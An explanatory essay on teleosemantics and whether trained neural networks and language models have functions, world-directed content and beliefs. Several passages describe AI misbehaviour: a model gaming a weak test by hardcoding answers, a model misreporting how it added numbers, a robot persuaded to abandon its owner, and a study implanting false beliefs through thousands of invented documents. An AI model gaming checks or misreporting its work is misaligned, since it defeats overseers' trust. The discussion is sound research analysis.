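Dennett then describes a machine that is much more like us. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule needs power and protection, and you can't rely on your descendants to provide them. A fixed capsule, even in a suitable place, couldn't move if someone decided to build a road there, so you put it inside a giant robot that can.

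The robot must recognise danger and find energy while you are unconscious. It may also meet robots that protect other sleepers, so it has to work out when to compete with them and when to form alliances. You can't foresee all this, so you have to let it make its own plans. Some of those plans may be bad for you. Another robot might persuade it to stop protecting you and do something else.

If artefacts have only derived intentionality, this robot doesn't really plan or decide anything, and its states have content only because you built it to protect you. Dennett replies that we are in much the same position. Richard Dawkins described living things as survival machines for their genes. Natural selection built us in a way that tends to preserve those genes, but we have goals of our own, which can conflict with preserving them, just as the robot's goals can conflict with yours. If the robot's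 content is derived because of what it was built for, then ours is too. And if we can have real beliefs despite our history, it isn't obvious why the robot can't.

Genes have no minds, so they cannot have purposes in mind as an engineer does. Dennett agrees that natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing. But it can still favour an organ for one of its effects and not another, and he thinks our purposes ultimately come from such selection. He welcomes the conclusion that they come from something that represents nothing. If their source had content of its own, we would have to explain where that content came from.

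Natural selection has no content of its own, so it is hard to see how we could borrow content from it. If it gave our states their content, that content is original in the ordinary sense, since nobody lent it to us. Dennett's comparison therefore doesn't show that human thoughts borrow their content as shopping lists do. But it does raise a problem for Searle, who needs to explain why a process that shapes a thing for a purpose can give it original content only if no engineer is involved. If the robot forms a plan in 2300 to reach a power station that nobody had thought of when its builder fell asleep, her intentions hardly determine what the plan is about. Searle can still appeal to his claim that content requires the possibility of consciousness, but that is an objection to any unconscious robot, however it was made.

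Dretske took a position between the two. He told Dennett that a robot could acquire original intentionality by learning, but couldn't have it at the moment of its creation. Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between when a state is acquiring its meaning and when it can be wrong, and that learning has no such line. Dennett added that if learning can give a state content within one lifetime, natural selection should be able to do so over many.

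### Does history settle what a thing is for?

No manual says what organs are for, and Dennett also concludes that when two accounts of an organ's function both have good support, no fact makes one of them correct. He thinks the same about what our thoughts mean. Millikan rejects this conclusion. For Dennett, even the Panamanian company's choice of the coin tester needs interpreting.

Dennett's view depends on the intentional stance, in which we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In the design stance, we predict that it will do what it was designed to do. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan takes their disagreement to be about which stance is more basic. She thinks it is the design stance, while Dennett thinks it is the intentional stance because we use it even to interpret nature's designs.

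Millikan starts by asking why a few sensible actions should lead us to expect more. If the marks on a small visible part of a sheet of paper matched the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm, you would expect the rest of the sheet to match the rest of the city only if you thought someone had drawn it as a map. Similarly, she says, a little rational behaviour is evidence of more to come only if we assume that something designed the creature to be rational. This seems right about the evidence we normally have. Swampman would be an exception if we knew whose double he was, because we could then predict his behaviour from his structure.

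Millikan also thinks Dennett's scepticism confuses missing evidence with missing facts. We may never find out why some organ evolved, but it still evolved in one particular way. Part of Dennett's case comes from W. V. Quine, who argued that there can be several ways of interpreting everything a person says, and that nothing makes one of them correct. Millikan replies that this argument can't apply to natural selection, which has no beliefs to interpret.

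She accepts that some functions are indeterminate, but thinks the problem is local. The peacock's tail, for example, is a compromise between flying and attracting mates. A sense organ under two such pressures might send an ambiguous signal, but that wouldn't make the animal's other signals ambiguous. She also allows that it is vague whether a frog's signal is about a fly or about nutrition. So even on her view, a complete record of the past wouldn't always determine one exact content. But if the Panamanian company selected the coin tester to detect quarter-balboas, that fact about its history doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the machine later.

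### What smoke alarms are for

Millikan discusses machines and organisms in the same terms. In her view, anything that behaves rationally in any detail was designed either by natural selection or by something that natural selection designed. We can predict that a smoke alarm will sound when there is smoke, even if we don't know what is inside it. The circuit diagram for a clothes dryer shows how the dryer is supposed to work, so it is useful when the dryer has stopped working.

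By her definition, an alarm can acquire a proper function in two ways. The first smoke alarm could get its function from the intention of the engineer who built it, since an intention is supposed to bring about what is intended. Later alarms can also get a function the way hearts do, if manufacturers keep copying a design because earlier alarms warned of smoke. In both cases, the alarm exists because of what something before it did or was supposed to do, and no one has to interpret that particular alarm to give it a function.

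A machine can do something regularly without that being part of its function. Dennett describes a chess computer that constantly brings its queen out early, although its program contains no instruction to do so. He says we can correctly describe it as thinking that it should. Millikan thinks this depends on where the habit comes from. If the habit follows logically from the design, the computer was designed to do it, just as her digestive system was designed to digest chocolate mousse, among other things. If the habit is merely an effect of the design, it is more like the way people flatten carpets by walking on them.

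Teleosemanticists therefore have no general reason to deny that a machine's states have functions, or even content. They can still deny that a smoke alarm has beliefs, for the same reasons that apply to a thermostat.

### Copying a program

Swampman resembles Davidson by coincidence, but a replica that a machine built from a scan of Davidson would have his features because he had them. It would meet Kingsbury's minimum conditions for being a copy. Millikan could then say that its heart was for pumping blood, provided pumping helps explain why there was a heart to copy. One of the replica's states might even be about Davidson's house, because it would come from a state that Davidson acquired by living there.

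Copying a program is like copying Davidson with the scanner. Suppose Joan installs a route planner on her new phone. Her copy has its instructions because the original file had them, and if a programmer had changed a line in that file, her copy would have the change too. People also keep copying the program because earlier copies helped them find their way. Her copy therefore has a proper function on Millikan's definition. If it works out a route no copy has worked out before, the state that stores the route can have a derived function, just as a new belief can.

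Copying a program doesn't give every part of it a function. A line of code that does nothing has no function, even if it survives in a million copies because nobody has bothered to remove it. A program's function can also change. If the drinks company in Panama copies American coin-testing software because it accepts quarter-balboas, detecting quarter-balboas becomes the function of the new copies.

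The true counterpart of Swampman would be a file that appeared on a blank disk by chance and happened to match the route planner exactly. It would give Joan the same directions, but on Millikan's theory its states wouldn't be about any roads. Anyone who thinks Swampman has beliefs will probably find this just as hard to accept. But if people noticed that the file worked and copied it for that reason, the new copies would have a history that gave them functions, like any other program.

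## Does training give a neural network functions, and do they concern the world or only text?

Joan's route planner has functions because programmers wrote its instructions and people kept copying them. A language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is an artificial neural network that produces text. Its output depends largely on billions of numbers set by an automatic procedure rather than a programmer. If those numbers have functions, the obvious place to look for them is the history of their adjustment. But that history consists largely of text, so the functions might concern only text. A model could then have states about the word "Lima" but none about the city.

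### From guessing words to passing tests

In a neural network, simple units pass numbers to one another along connections. Each connection has a weight, which determines how much one unit affects the next. A language model divides a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. After many layers of calculation, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next.

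The network's weights start random. Pre-training takes a passage someone has written, compares the network's probabilities for the next token with the token that came next, and changes the weights slightly to make that token more probable in that context. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, notes that this stage usually takes more computing power, time and money than any other.

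A network that only continues text makes a poor assistant, since one plausible continuation of a question is another question. Developers therefore train it further, which is called fine-tuning. In one method, people judge the model's answers, and training adjusts the weights to make the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. In another, a program checks whether the model succeeded at a task, for example by running code the model wrote.

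### One step for one weight

Imagine a tiny network that has to complete "The capital of Peru is" with either "Lima" or "Cusco". Only one connection matters. It carries a signal of 1 when the text asks for Peru's capital, so the score for "Lima" is the connection's weight, *w*. The score for "Cusco" is always 0. The network turns these scores into a probability for "Lima" with the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*w*)).

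If *w* starts at 0, *p* is 0.5. Suppose the next word in the text is "Lima". The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right word. Here the error is 0.693, and it would be 0 if the network had been certain of "Lima".

The procedure then calculates the slope of the error, which is the rate at which the error changes as the weight changes. In this network the slope is *p* − 1, or −0.5, so a small increase in the weight lowers the error by about half as much. The procedure moves the weight in the direction that reduces the error, by the size of the slope times a step size that the engineers chose. With a step size of 0.4, the weight goes from 0 to 0.2, the probability of "Lima" rises to 0.55, and the error falls to 0.598.

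Selection could produce the same weight in a different way. Suppose the engineers make ten copies of the network, with weights of −0.20, −0.16, −0.12, −0.08, −0.04, 0.04, 0.08, 0.12, 0.16 and 0.20. They test all ten on the same sentence, keep the copy with the smallest error and delete the rest. The copy at −0.20 has the largest error, 0.798, and the copy at 0.20 has the smallest.

Both procedures end with a weight of 0.2, but for different reasons. In the second, the engineers kept a copy that had already predicted "Lima" better than its rivals. The first adopted 0.2 without trying it, because the network's performance at 0 implied that a higher weight would do better. This is a problem for applying Neander's definition, on which a thing's function is something that earlier things of its type did. A single training step looks more like a carpenter measuring a door and planing a little off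 the edge.

### Is the weight kept for its effect?

The difference matters less over many steps. If the next text also continues with "Lima", the weight rises from 0.2 to 0.38. If it continues with "Cusco" instead, the slope is 0.55 and the weight falls to −0.02. If nine in ten texts have "Lima" at this point in the long run, the weight will settle near 2.2, where the probability of "Lima" is 0.9 and nine small increases balance one large decrease. If the weight drifts away from this value, the network makes larger errors on average, and those errors bring it back.

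So the weight stays near 2.2 because of how the network performs with weights around that value. Natural selection maintains established traits in much the same way. If the connection had always carried a signal of 0, the slope would also have been 0, and the weight would have kept its random starting value and had no function.

Whether training is selection in the full sense depends on what selection requires. Each value of a weight derives from the previous one, which resembles copying, but there is only one lineage. Garson requires competition instead of copying, and training does involve some competition. If two connections could each make "Lima" more probable, then as one contributes more, the error shrinks, and so do the adjustments to the other. Deciding whether weights form a population is no easier than it was for synapses.

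Derived functions offer a way round this dispute. Engineers keep using the training procedure because it has produced networks that do well by whatever measure they chose. The procedure therefore has the relational function of fitting a network to whatever data and measure of success it receives, much as a photocopier has the function of copying whatever page it receives. A weight that the procedure sets can derive a function from it, even if no earlier network had that weight. The activity that the weights produce in response to a new sentence can derive a function in turn, much as a new belief does from the mechanisms that form beliefs. This argument seems stronger than the analogy with natural selection because it doesn't depend on whether a single training step counts as selection.

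It leaves open what these functions are, though. In the tiny network, the weight's function is to make "Lima" probable after certain words, and it isn't obvious that this has anything to do with Peru.

### Guessing a move and winning a game

The measure of success also affects whether a network could have anything like an intention. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) compares two kinds of training. Supervised learning adjusts the network towards a given right answer for each input, while reinforcement learning makes outputs that lead to reward more likely. Researchers call systems trained by reinforcement learning "agents", and Butlin agrees with the label.

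Both kinds of system learn to produce outputs selectively in response to inputs, which meets Dretske's criteria for agency. But Butlin argues that only reinforcement learning is sensitive to how useful an output is later. It produces systems that exploit how their outputs affect their next inputs.

Two chess programs illustrate the difference. One learns from old games to predict a master's next move, and the other plays thousands of games and gets a reward when it wins. Both may learn to sacrifice a bishop. The first program has the state behind that move because masters moved that way in such positions, while the second has it because the sacrifice led to a win ten moves later. The second program's state is therefore a better candidate for a directive state, which is supposed to bring something about.

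Pre-training resembles the first program's training. When a model writes, its own words become part of its input. In pre-training, however, the next input is what the human author wrote, whatever the model would have written, so a word doesn't become more probable because of what it leads to. Fine-tuning can change this, because a rating or a test usually applies to a whole answer. The opening words of a proof may then become more probable because proofs that start that way tend to succeed.

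### Robust and stabilised outcomes

The theory in Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) fits trained networks more easily than Neander's definition does. For Shea, a system has the task of producing an outcome if the outcome is robust and stabilised. An outcome is robust if the system produces it from a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. It is stabilised if the system's tendency to produce it persists because of the outcome's past consequences. Learning from feedback can stabilise an outcome, and so can natural selection.

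A rat meets both conditions if it can find its way to food from several starting points and does so because it has found food before. Something inside the rat then represents the world if it is related to the world in a way the rat can use, and the rat's use of that relation explains how it gets to the food. The relation might be a correlation, as with a cell that is active when the rat is near a wall, or a resemblance in structure, like that between a map and a town.

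As Landau and Keren (2026) explain in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled content when he walks out of the swamp, but thinks he can acquire it as he interacts with things and learns from feedback. Landau and Keren conclude that the lack of an evolutionary past need not prevent a language model from representing things either.

A language model seems to satisfy Shea's conditions for having a task. It predicts words well in sentences that were not in its training data, and training stabilised its tendency to do so. But we can describe the outcome either as giving a high probability to the word "Lima" or as identifying the capital of Peru. Only the second gives the model a world-involving function, one that concerns things outside its text or data. To choose between them, we need to know which outcome training stabilised.

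### Would a false text have done as well?

In 2021 Butlin argued that GPT-3, a language model, had only functions concerning language. He held that a system's internal representations depend on what the whole system is for. He imagined a medical chatbot that questions patients and recommends treatment. The quality of its recommendations would depend on whether the patient really had a rash, so it would need to keep track of rashes, even though it received only text. GPT-3 only needed to continue a text in a likely way, so Butlin concluded that it could represent the word "rash" but not rashes.

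Butlin replied to the objection that models like GPT-3 answer many factual questions correctly by arguing that likely sentences tend to agree with the facts. The tiny network shows how little the facts themselves need to contribute. Its weight settled near 2.2 because nine in ten texts contained "Lima". If nine in ten had contained "Cusco", the weight would have settled near −2.2, and the network's errors would have been just as small. A use that played no part in shaping a device doesn't give it a proper function, so the fact that people later used GPT-3 to find things out doesn't give it one. Similarly, if a soldier's Bible stops a bullet and saves his life, stopping bullets doesn't become its function.

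In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant reaches a similar conclusion by asking what a language model represents, in the sense that a scientific model represents something. He answers that it represents a class of appropriate linguistic production that the model's makers have constructed, and does not directly represent the world.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) defends the opposite view, arguing that patterns of activity in language models can be true or false and can refer to things in the world. Part of the evidence is that these patterns carry information about the world, as informational theories of content require. They almost certainly carry some, because the people who wrote the training texts mostly drew on their observations of the world.

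But carrying information isn't enough for a teleosemanticist. The text stands between the model and Lima, much as the magnetic field stands between the bacterium and the sediment. Millikan settled that case by asking what the bacterium's ancestors had benefited from. If we apply the same test to a model that has only had pre-training, the answer is text. How well the model does depends on whether it matches what the author wrote, regardless of whether its prediction is true. This seems to be the best reason for accepting Butlin's conclusion, at least about ordinary facts.

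The correct continuation of a text sometimes depends on more than what people have written before. For example, there may be no record of what follows "347 + 589 =" because nobody has ever written it. A network can still predict "936" if its weights produce a pattern of activity that depends on the sum. It is less natural to describe this pattern as being only about which words go together.

### An octopus on the telegraph

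An older version of the dispute about text is what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem. In 1990 he asked whether someone could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone, since every definition leads only to more Chinese words. Similarly, a computer that manipulates symbols seems to have no way to connect them to anything but other symbols.

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller told a story about two castaways on neighbouring islands who send each other messages over a telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the castaways itself. Its replies may seem sensible, but it has never connected the signal for "coconut" with a coconut. Bender and Koller think a language model is in the same position.

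In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that a language model's internal states can be about the world, not only about text, even if the model has no senses or body. They take two conditions for this from teleosemantics. The states must stand in suitable causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying that information.

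Coelho Mollo and Millière think text is enough for the first condition. People write about dogs and elections because they have dealt with them, so text bears traces of both. The route is indirect, but Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people also learn about quarks and ancient cities from books and instruments. They acknowledge that a language model differs substantially from people because it depends on such routes for everything.

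For the second condition, they rely mainly on fine-tuning. Developers fine-tune chatbots partly for accuracy, which depends on how the world is. If a state survives this training because it carries information that helps the model give true answers, it has the function of carrying that information. They suggest more tentatively that pre-training alone may be enough in domains with strict rules. A network that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may develop states that track the position of the pieces, because the position determines which moves are legal.

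The board game supports their view for the same reason the sum does. But a record of a game is an unusual text because the rules leave little room for a false one, while most writing about Peru could more easily be false.

### Does fine-tuning reward truth or agreement?

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses teleosemantics to reach a different conclusion, that language models have serious difficulty meeting the condition about selection history. On its account, states in a pre-trained model represent statistics about which words appear together. Fine-tuning changes what these states represent, but only to what people believe, as expressed in texts and in their judgements of the model's answers.

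An example shows why the second claim is plausible. Suppose people judge 100 answers. They approve 90 true answers and six false ones they believe are true, and they reject four true answers they believe are false. The reward then matches their beliefs in all 100 cases but matches the truth in only 90.

The ten mismatches alone don't settle the question, because the beaver splash meant danger even though nine in ten were false alarms. But the beavers benefited only when the danger was real, whereas the six false answers received the same reward as the true ones. In every case, the answer was rewarded because somebody agreed with it.

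Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the developers want accuracy, and that asking people is only their way of getting it. A factory might adjust its thermometers until they agree with a reference thermometer that reads two degrees too high. The thermometers would still be wrong, because the manufacturer meant them to show the temperature. Similarly, a fine-tuned model may have the function of giving true answers by giving answers that people accept. Its states could then inherit both functions, and we would again have to ask which one determines their content.

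Papineau's reply about the kimu suggests one way to decide. He thought that a state which serves many purposes is about whatever condition makes all of them succeed. A child might learn the word "blue" partly by pleasing adults, but she also uses what she learned to find her blue cup, and the adults' approval won't help her if the cup is green. Similarly, if training rewards a model for using the same state in quizzes, travel plans and programs that calculate distances, the condition that makes all these uses succeed may be Lima's actual location rather than what anyone believes about it. The state is more plausibly about human belief if training rewards only approval. So the answer may differ between models, and even between two states of one model.

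The answer matters in practice because it affects whether a model that repeats a popular mistake about Peru has misrepresented its subject. If the model's states concern only what people write or believe, it has represented its subject correctly, as an accurate opinion poll does when it reports a false belief. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that a system can understand things without having states directed at the world. Even if that is so, such a system wouldn't have beliefs about Joan's umbrella, because a belief about the umbrella is supposed to match where the umbrella is.

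### Maps that nobody reads

The rat's map suggests another way that text could connect a network to the world. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, considers theories on which an internal structure represents something partly by resembling it, where resemblance is a mapping that preserves relations. In a rat's hippocampus, for instance, cells that respond to neighbouring places tend to be strongly connected. On some models of animal planning, the brain uses these connections to find a short route before the animal moves.

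Researchers have found such resemblances in language models too. Words for similar colours cause similar patterns of activity, and historical events fall roughly in date order along certain directions in a model's activity. In an early network that assigned each word a list of numbers, subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gave roughly the numbers for "queen".

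Williams warns that such resemblances are easy to find. We can pair three mugs of different heights with Quito, Lima and Santiago so that the taller mug always goes with the more northerly city. The mugs don't represent South America, because nothing uses this correspondence. A correspondence makes something a representation only if it helps explain how a system succeeds at some task.

Some researchers have observed that large models of different kinds come to organise information in similar ways, and have suggested that the models are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren object that similarity between two models doesn't determine what either represents. They also report a 2026 analysis by Gröger and colleagues, which found that the number of accidental correlations grows with model size. When Gröger's team controlled for this, many of the apparent similarities disappeared,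 though some more local ones remained.

Even if the resemblance between a model's activity and the colours is no accident, the model may not represent the colours. People may write about red and orange in similar ways because the colours are similar. The model's activity might then resemble the colours only because it resembles the pattern of words, which in turn resembles the colours. If the pattern of words explains the model's success more directly, it is the better candidate for what the model represents.

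Williams takes seriously the possibility that models trained on text represent the world in this way, provided that they use a correspondence with the world to succeed at some task. He recognises that models confined to text don't seem to have tasks of the right sort. An experimenter could try to show that a model uses its map by altering the model's activity so that the map puts Lima north of Quito, then checking whether the model's directions change to match. If they did, that would be good evidence that the model uses the map. It still wouldn't show whether the model uses it to get travellers to Lima or to predict what a guidebook would say, so the argument from structure also depends on what the model is for.

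### A sentence can mean something when its producer doesn't

Joan could read aloud a sentence in Quechua without knowing the language. The sentence would have a meaning, and it might be false, but reading it wouldn't give Joan any belief about its subject. We can therefore ask what a model's sentences mean without first settling what its internal states are about.

Grindrod argues that philosophers have mostly applied the wrong theories to language models. They have used theories of what makes mental states meaningful, which he doubts the models satisfy. Theories of what makes *words* meaningful fit the models much better. An ant that happens to trace the shape of a sentence in the sand hasn't used the sentence, because the shape, unlike a language model's words, has no connection with anyone's language.

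Grindrod applies Millikan's theory, among others. On her view, words have proper functions because people copy them from one another and keep copying them because they have been useful to speakers and hearers. "Lima" has survived because it helps people communicate about Lima. A chatbot produces the word "Lima" because people produced it before, so its word belongs to the same family as theirs. This looks like a direct application of her definition, and it doesn't require deciding whether anything inside the chatbot is about Lima.

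Grindrod also applies Gareth Evans's account of names. Evans distinguished people whose dealings with a name's bearer keep the name attached to it from people who merely pick up the name and use it. Joan's neighbours can introduce a name for a new baby because they have met the baby. Grindrod thinks a language model can use such a name meaningfully but can't introduce it or keep it attached to its bearer as the neighbours can.

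Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, likewise traces any reference in a language model to human practice, but thinks we also need to explain how a model uses what it inherits. A model can respond differently to Paris in France and Paris in Texas, and the history of the word doesn't explain how. Rhee answers that training turns the relations between words in human language into stable numerical relations inside the model. He concludes that language models may have a derivative kind of reference, which depends on language and falls short of human reference.

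If Grindrod is right, a chatbot's false sentence about Lima is not evidence that the chatbot has a false belief about Lima. The sentence would be false whether or not the chatbot had such a belief, just as a misprint in a timetable is false even though the timetable has no beliefs.

### What does 550 mean?

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe an imaginary bank that uses a neural network called SmartCredit. A customer, Lucie, applies for a mortgage, and the network gives her a very poor credit score of 550. Lucie wants to know what makes the number an assessment of how creditworthy she is. The bank shows her the network's roughly 150,000 connections, but these don't answer her question. With different training data, the same initial program could have ended up estimating people's political affiliations.

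Cappelen and Dever think the answer lies partly outside the network, in its history and surroundings. Many philosophers say something similar about human thought and language, but Cappelen and Dever argue that existing theories of this kind are too closely modelled on human beings. A theory of names, for example, might begin with someone looking at a baby and deciding what to call it. They propose to identify a more general relation that includes this human case, and then ask whether an artificial system has its own version of it. SmartCredit might therefore have contents like ours even if it acquired them differently.

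This strategy makes sense, since without it we would risk denying content to a machine merely because it had no eyes. But we can make almost any relation look like a version of ours if we describe it generally enough. Cappelen and Dever themselves say we need guidance on how to choose between theories of content.

SmartCredit is also a simple example of the problem about human judges, because its programmers trained it to match scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. A score of 550 might therefore mean that Lucie is a poor risk, or that an assessor would have called her one. If the assessors were prejudiced against people from her part of town, the score could be wrong on the first reading and right on the second. If the bank had instead trained the network on whether past borrowers repaid their loans, the assessors' opinions would not have affected which weights survived,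 and the first reading would be much easier to defend.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that the contents might be alien. Training might favour a state that tracks a feature of the world we have no word for but that matters for prediction or reward. We would then be wrong to label the state "creditworthiness" or "Lima", even if we were right that it represented something.

### Code that has to run

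Some training tasks reward a model for real outcomes. When a model writes a program and a computer runs it, the reward depends on what the program does, not on anyone's opinion of it. If a state helps the model succeed because it matches how the computer will behave, there is a good case that the state's function concerns the world. But it concerns only a small part of the world. For example, training a model to write sorting programs does not reward it for tracking where Lima is.

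The function also covers only what the test checks. Suppose a program is supposed to sort any list, but the test uses the same three lists every time. A model could earn full marks by writing a program that recognises those lists and prints the answers. Training would then favour states for passing the test, not for sorting. The same problem arises with human approval, except that here the judge is automatic. A better test would fix it, and in this case one is easy to imagine.

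A camera or a body isn't enough to give a network functions that concern the world, even though a body lets it act on things directly. In the first version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) imagined an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does. Engineers train a network on millions of lifetimes of these recordings to predict what comes next. Its training data are as rich as human experience, but like a language model, it only learns to continue a record of other people's dealings with the world. Similarly, connecting a language model to a robot's controls doesn't give the model's states new functions just because its text now makes the robot move.

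Coelho Mollo and Millière think some recent robots are different. They mention Google's Gemini Robotics and the π-series from the company Physical Intelligence. Both are trained on images and language combined with records of the robot's bodily states and movements. In their view, this training preserves some of a robot's internal states because those states help it produce a particular result in its surroundings.

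Butlin's distinction suggests some caution here. A robot can learn to put a cup on a shelf by imitating recorded demonstrations. Training then rewards it for moving its arm like the demonstrator, even if the cup would have fallen. If training instead rewards it for getting the cup onto the shelf, the cup's final position determines which states survive. Only this second kind of training directly favours states that are supposed to match the position of the cup, or to change it. Demonstrations may still favour such states indirectly, since people usually record successful ones.

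Many systems now combine a language model with search, stored notes and other programs, which makes it harder to say which thing has the function. Suppose such a system looks up the trains to the coast, writes the times in a file, and an hour later reads the file to book Joan a ticket. The file's function is to match the timetable, and the part of the system that books the ticket relies on it. Writing the file did not change any weights in the language model. If the file represents when the train leaves, it does so for the system as a whole, and we would overlook this if we asked only what the language model represents.

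## Do language models have states that do the work of beliefs and intentions?

We can usually find out whether Joan believes there is an umbrella in the closet by asking her. Asking a language model tells us much less. Its training text is full of people expressing their beliefs, so it could produce the sentence "I believe that Lima is the capital of Peru" even if none of its internal states functioned as a belief.

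A model's account of its own workings can also be wrong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. It correctly answered 95 and said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when they traced the calculation inside the model, they found one process that put the sum at about 92 and another that worked out that it had to end in 5. The model had learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but had learned to add in a different way. People misdescribe their own thinking too, so the mistake is not evidence that the model lacks beliefs, but it does mean that researchers have to examine the model's internal processes rather than rely on its explanations.

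Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, which is pointless with a language model that may not care about money. However, researchers can read every number in a model's activity, change any of them and run the model again from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a brain.

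### A board that nobody described

In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on 64 squares. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes how Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model in 2022 on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. There are far too many possible games to memorise, yet the model learned to continue the lists with mostly legal moves.

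To find out how, Li's team trained probes. A probe is a simple classifier, separate from the model, that learns to predict some piece of information from the model's internal activity. These probes classified each square as black, white or empty, and were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.

The probes alone don't show that the model keeps track of the board. Its activity might record only the moves so far, and the probes might have learned to work out the board from them. In teleosemantic terms, a probe is a consumer that the researchers added, like the computer that read a paralysed man's plans from his brain. If the model represents the board, some later part of the model itself has to use information about the board.

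Researchers can test for such a consumer by intervening on the activity. Li's team altered it so that the probes indicated that a disc had changed colour, then let the model continue. The model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced that board. Later stages of the model therefore rely on this activity. Training probably preserved the activity because it matched the board position, as Coelho Mollo and Millière suggested about board games, so it plausibly has a proper function too.

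Researchers still choose the labels on a probe. In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that the model's activity separated the current player's discs from the opponent's much more simply than it separated black from white. "Black" may therefore have been a slightly wrong translation, though it was good enough for the interventions to work.

A model can also perform well with a poor map. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained models on taxi routes through Manhattan. The models gave nearly perfect directions, but their answers implied a street map with streets that don't exist, and they handled detours badly.

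### How much does a probe tell us?

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives a more exact account of what a state needs besides information. On his account, a state represents some feature if four things are true. It carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour that concerns the feature, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. A map of Toronto meets these conditions when someone navigates by it, but not when someone only uses it to soak up spilled milk. (Yetman takes no position on whether such states are beliefs.)

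He measures information by how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. The information that Y carries about X is I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is our uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know Y. Suppose half the sentences in a test are true, so we start with one bit of uncertainty about each. If a probe is right about 80 per cent of the true sentences and 80 per cent of the false ones, 0.72 bits remain, and its answer carries 0.28 bits. A probe that was right about only 20 per cent of each would carry just as much information, because we could reverse its answers. Information alone therefore doesn't determine which of two states means "true" for the model, and we have to look at how the model uses them.

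Most probes for belief look for a general difference between how a model processes true and false sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for such a representation, each a matter of degree. *Accuracy* requires it to be mostly right about things we expect the model to know. *Coherence* requires it to treat rewordings alike, and to mark "Paris is not in France" as false if it marks "Paris is in France" as true. *Uniformity* requires the same representation to work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers. *Use* requires the model to rely on it when producing text, as a believer relies on beliefs.

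Early probes failed some of these tests. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on sentences such as "Penguins can fly", aiming only for accuracy, and the results looked impressive. Levinstein and Herrmann then added negated sentences, such as "Penguins cannot fly". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when they trained the probes on other negated sentences.

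This could happen if a probe detected only whether a sentence mentions things that usually go together. It would correctly mark "Paris is the capital of France" as true, but it would also mark "Paris is not the capital of France" as true. It would be right half the time on equal numbers of plain and negated sentences.

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues looked for something in a language model's activity that behaves like a probability, in that its values for a sentence and its negation add up to one. This test of coherence can be used without knowing which sentences are true. But Herrmann and Levinstein point out that many properties other than truth are coherent in this way, such as being believed by most Westerners, and that this method also proved fragile.

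Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023) also altered the activity that seemed to mark a sentence as true and checked whether the model became worse at judging the sentence. Worse judgments are evidence that the model uses that activity. But they found that the pattern differed between positive and negative statements about the same cities, which is some evidence against uniformity.

Failing the uniformity test may not matter much for belief. Joan can believe that there is an umbrella in the closet without attaching a single inner mark to every truth. On Millikan's theory, a belief has to match the world but doesn't have to be represented as matching it. Herrmann and Levinstein themselves call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, because without it researchers wouldn't know where to look for the next belief.

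Researchers have become good at finding concepts in a model's activity, but David Chalmers points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a belief is an attitude to a whole proposition. Activity for "Lima" and "capital" might occur when a model takes Lima to be the capital of Peru, when it doubts this, or when it is only composing a quiz question. Chalmers proposes that the field work towards "thought logging", a method that would record a system's attitudes to propositions over time. A truth probe is a start, but it covers only sentences that a researcher has already chosen to test.

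### Cakes at 450 degrees

Researchers can also study beliefs by trying to create them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. Some were plausible, such as the claim that a golfer had turned down a move to a rival tour. Others contradicted basic science, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

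The researchers compared three ways of getting a model to accept the claim. The first was to assert it persuasively in the prompt, the text that a model receives before it answers. The second was to make small, targeted changes to the model's weights. The third was to train the model further on about 40,000 invented documents that presupposed the claim, such as news articles and textbook passages, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

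One of the claims was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test how widely the model applied it, Slocum and colleagues had the model write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out ambiguous responses. Prompting and training on documents both usually produced responses that fitted the false claim, unless the claim was wildly implausible, but the targeted changes mostly failed to do so.

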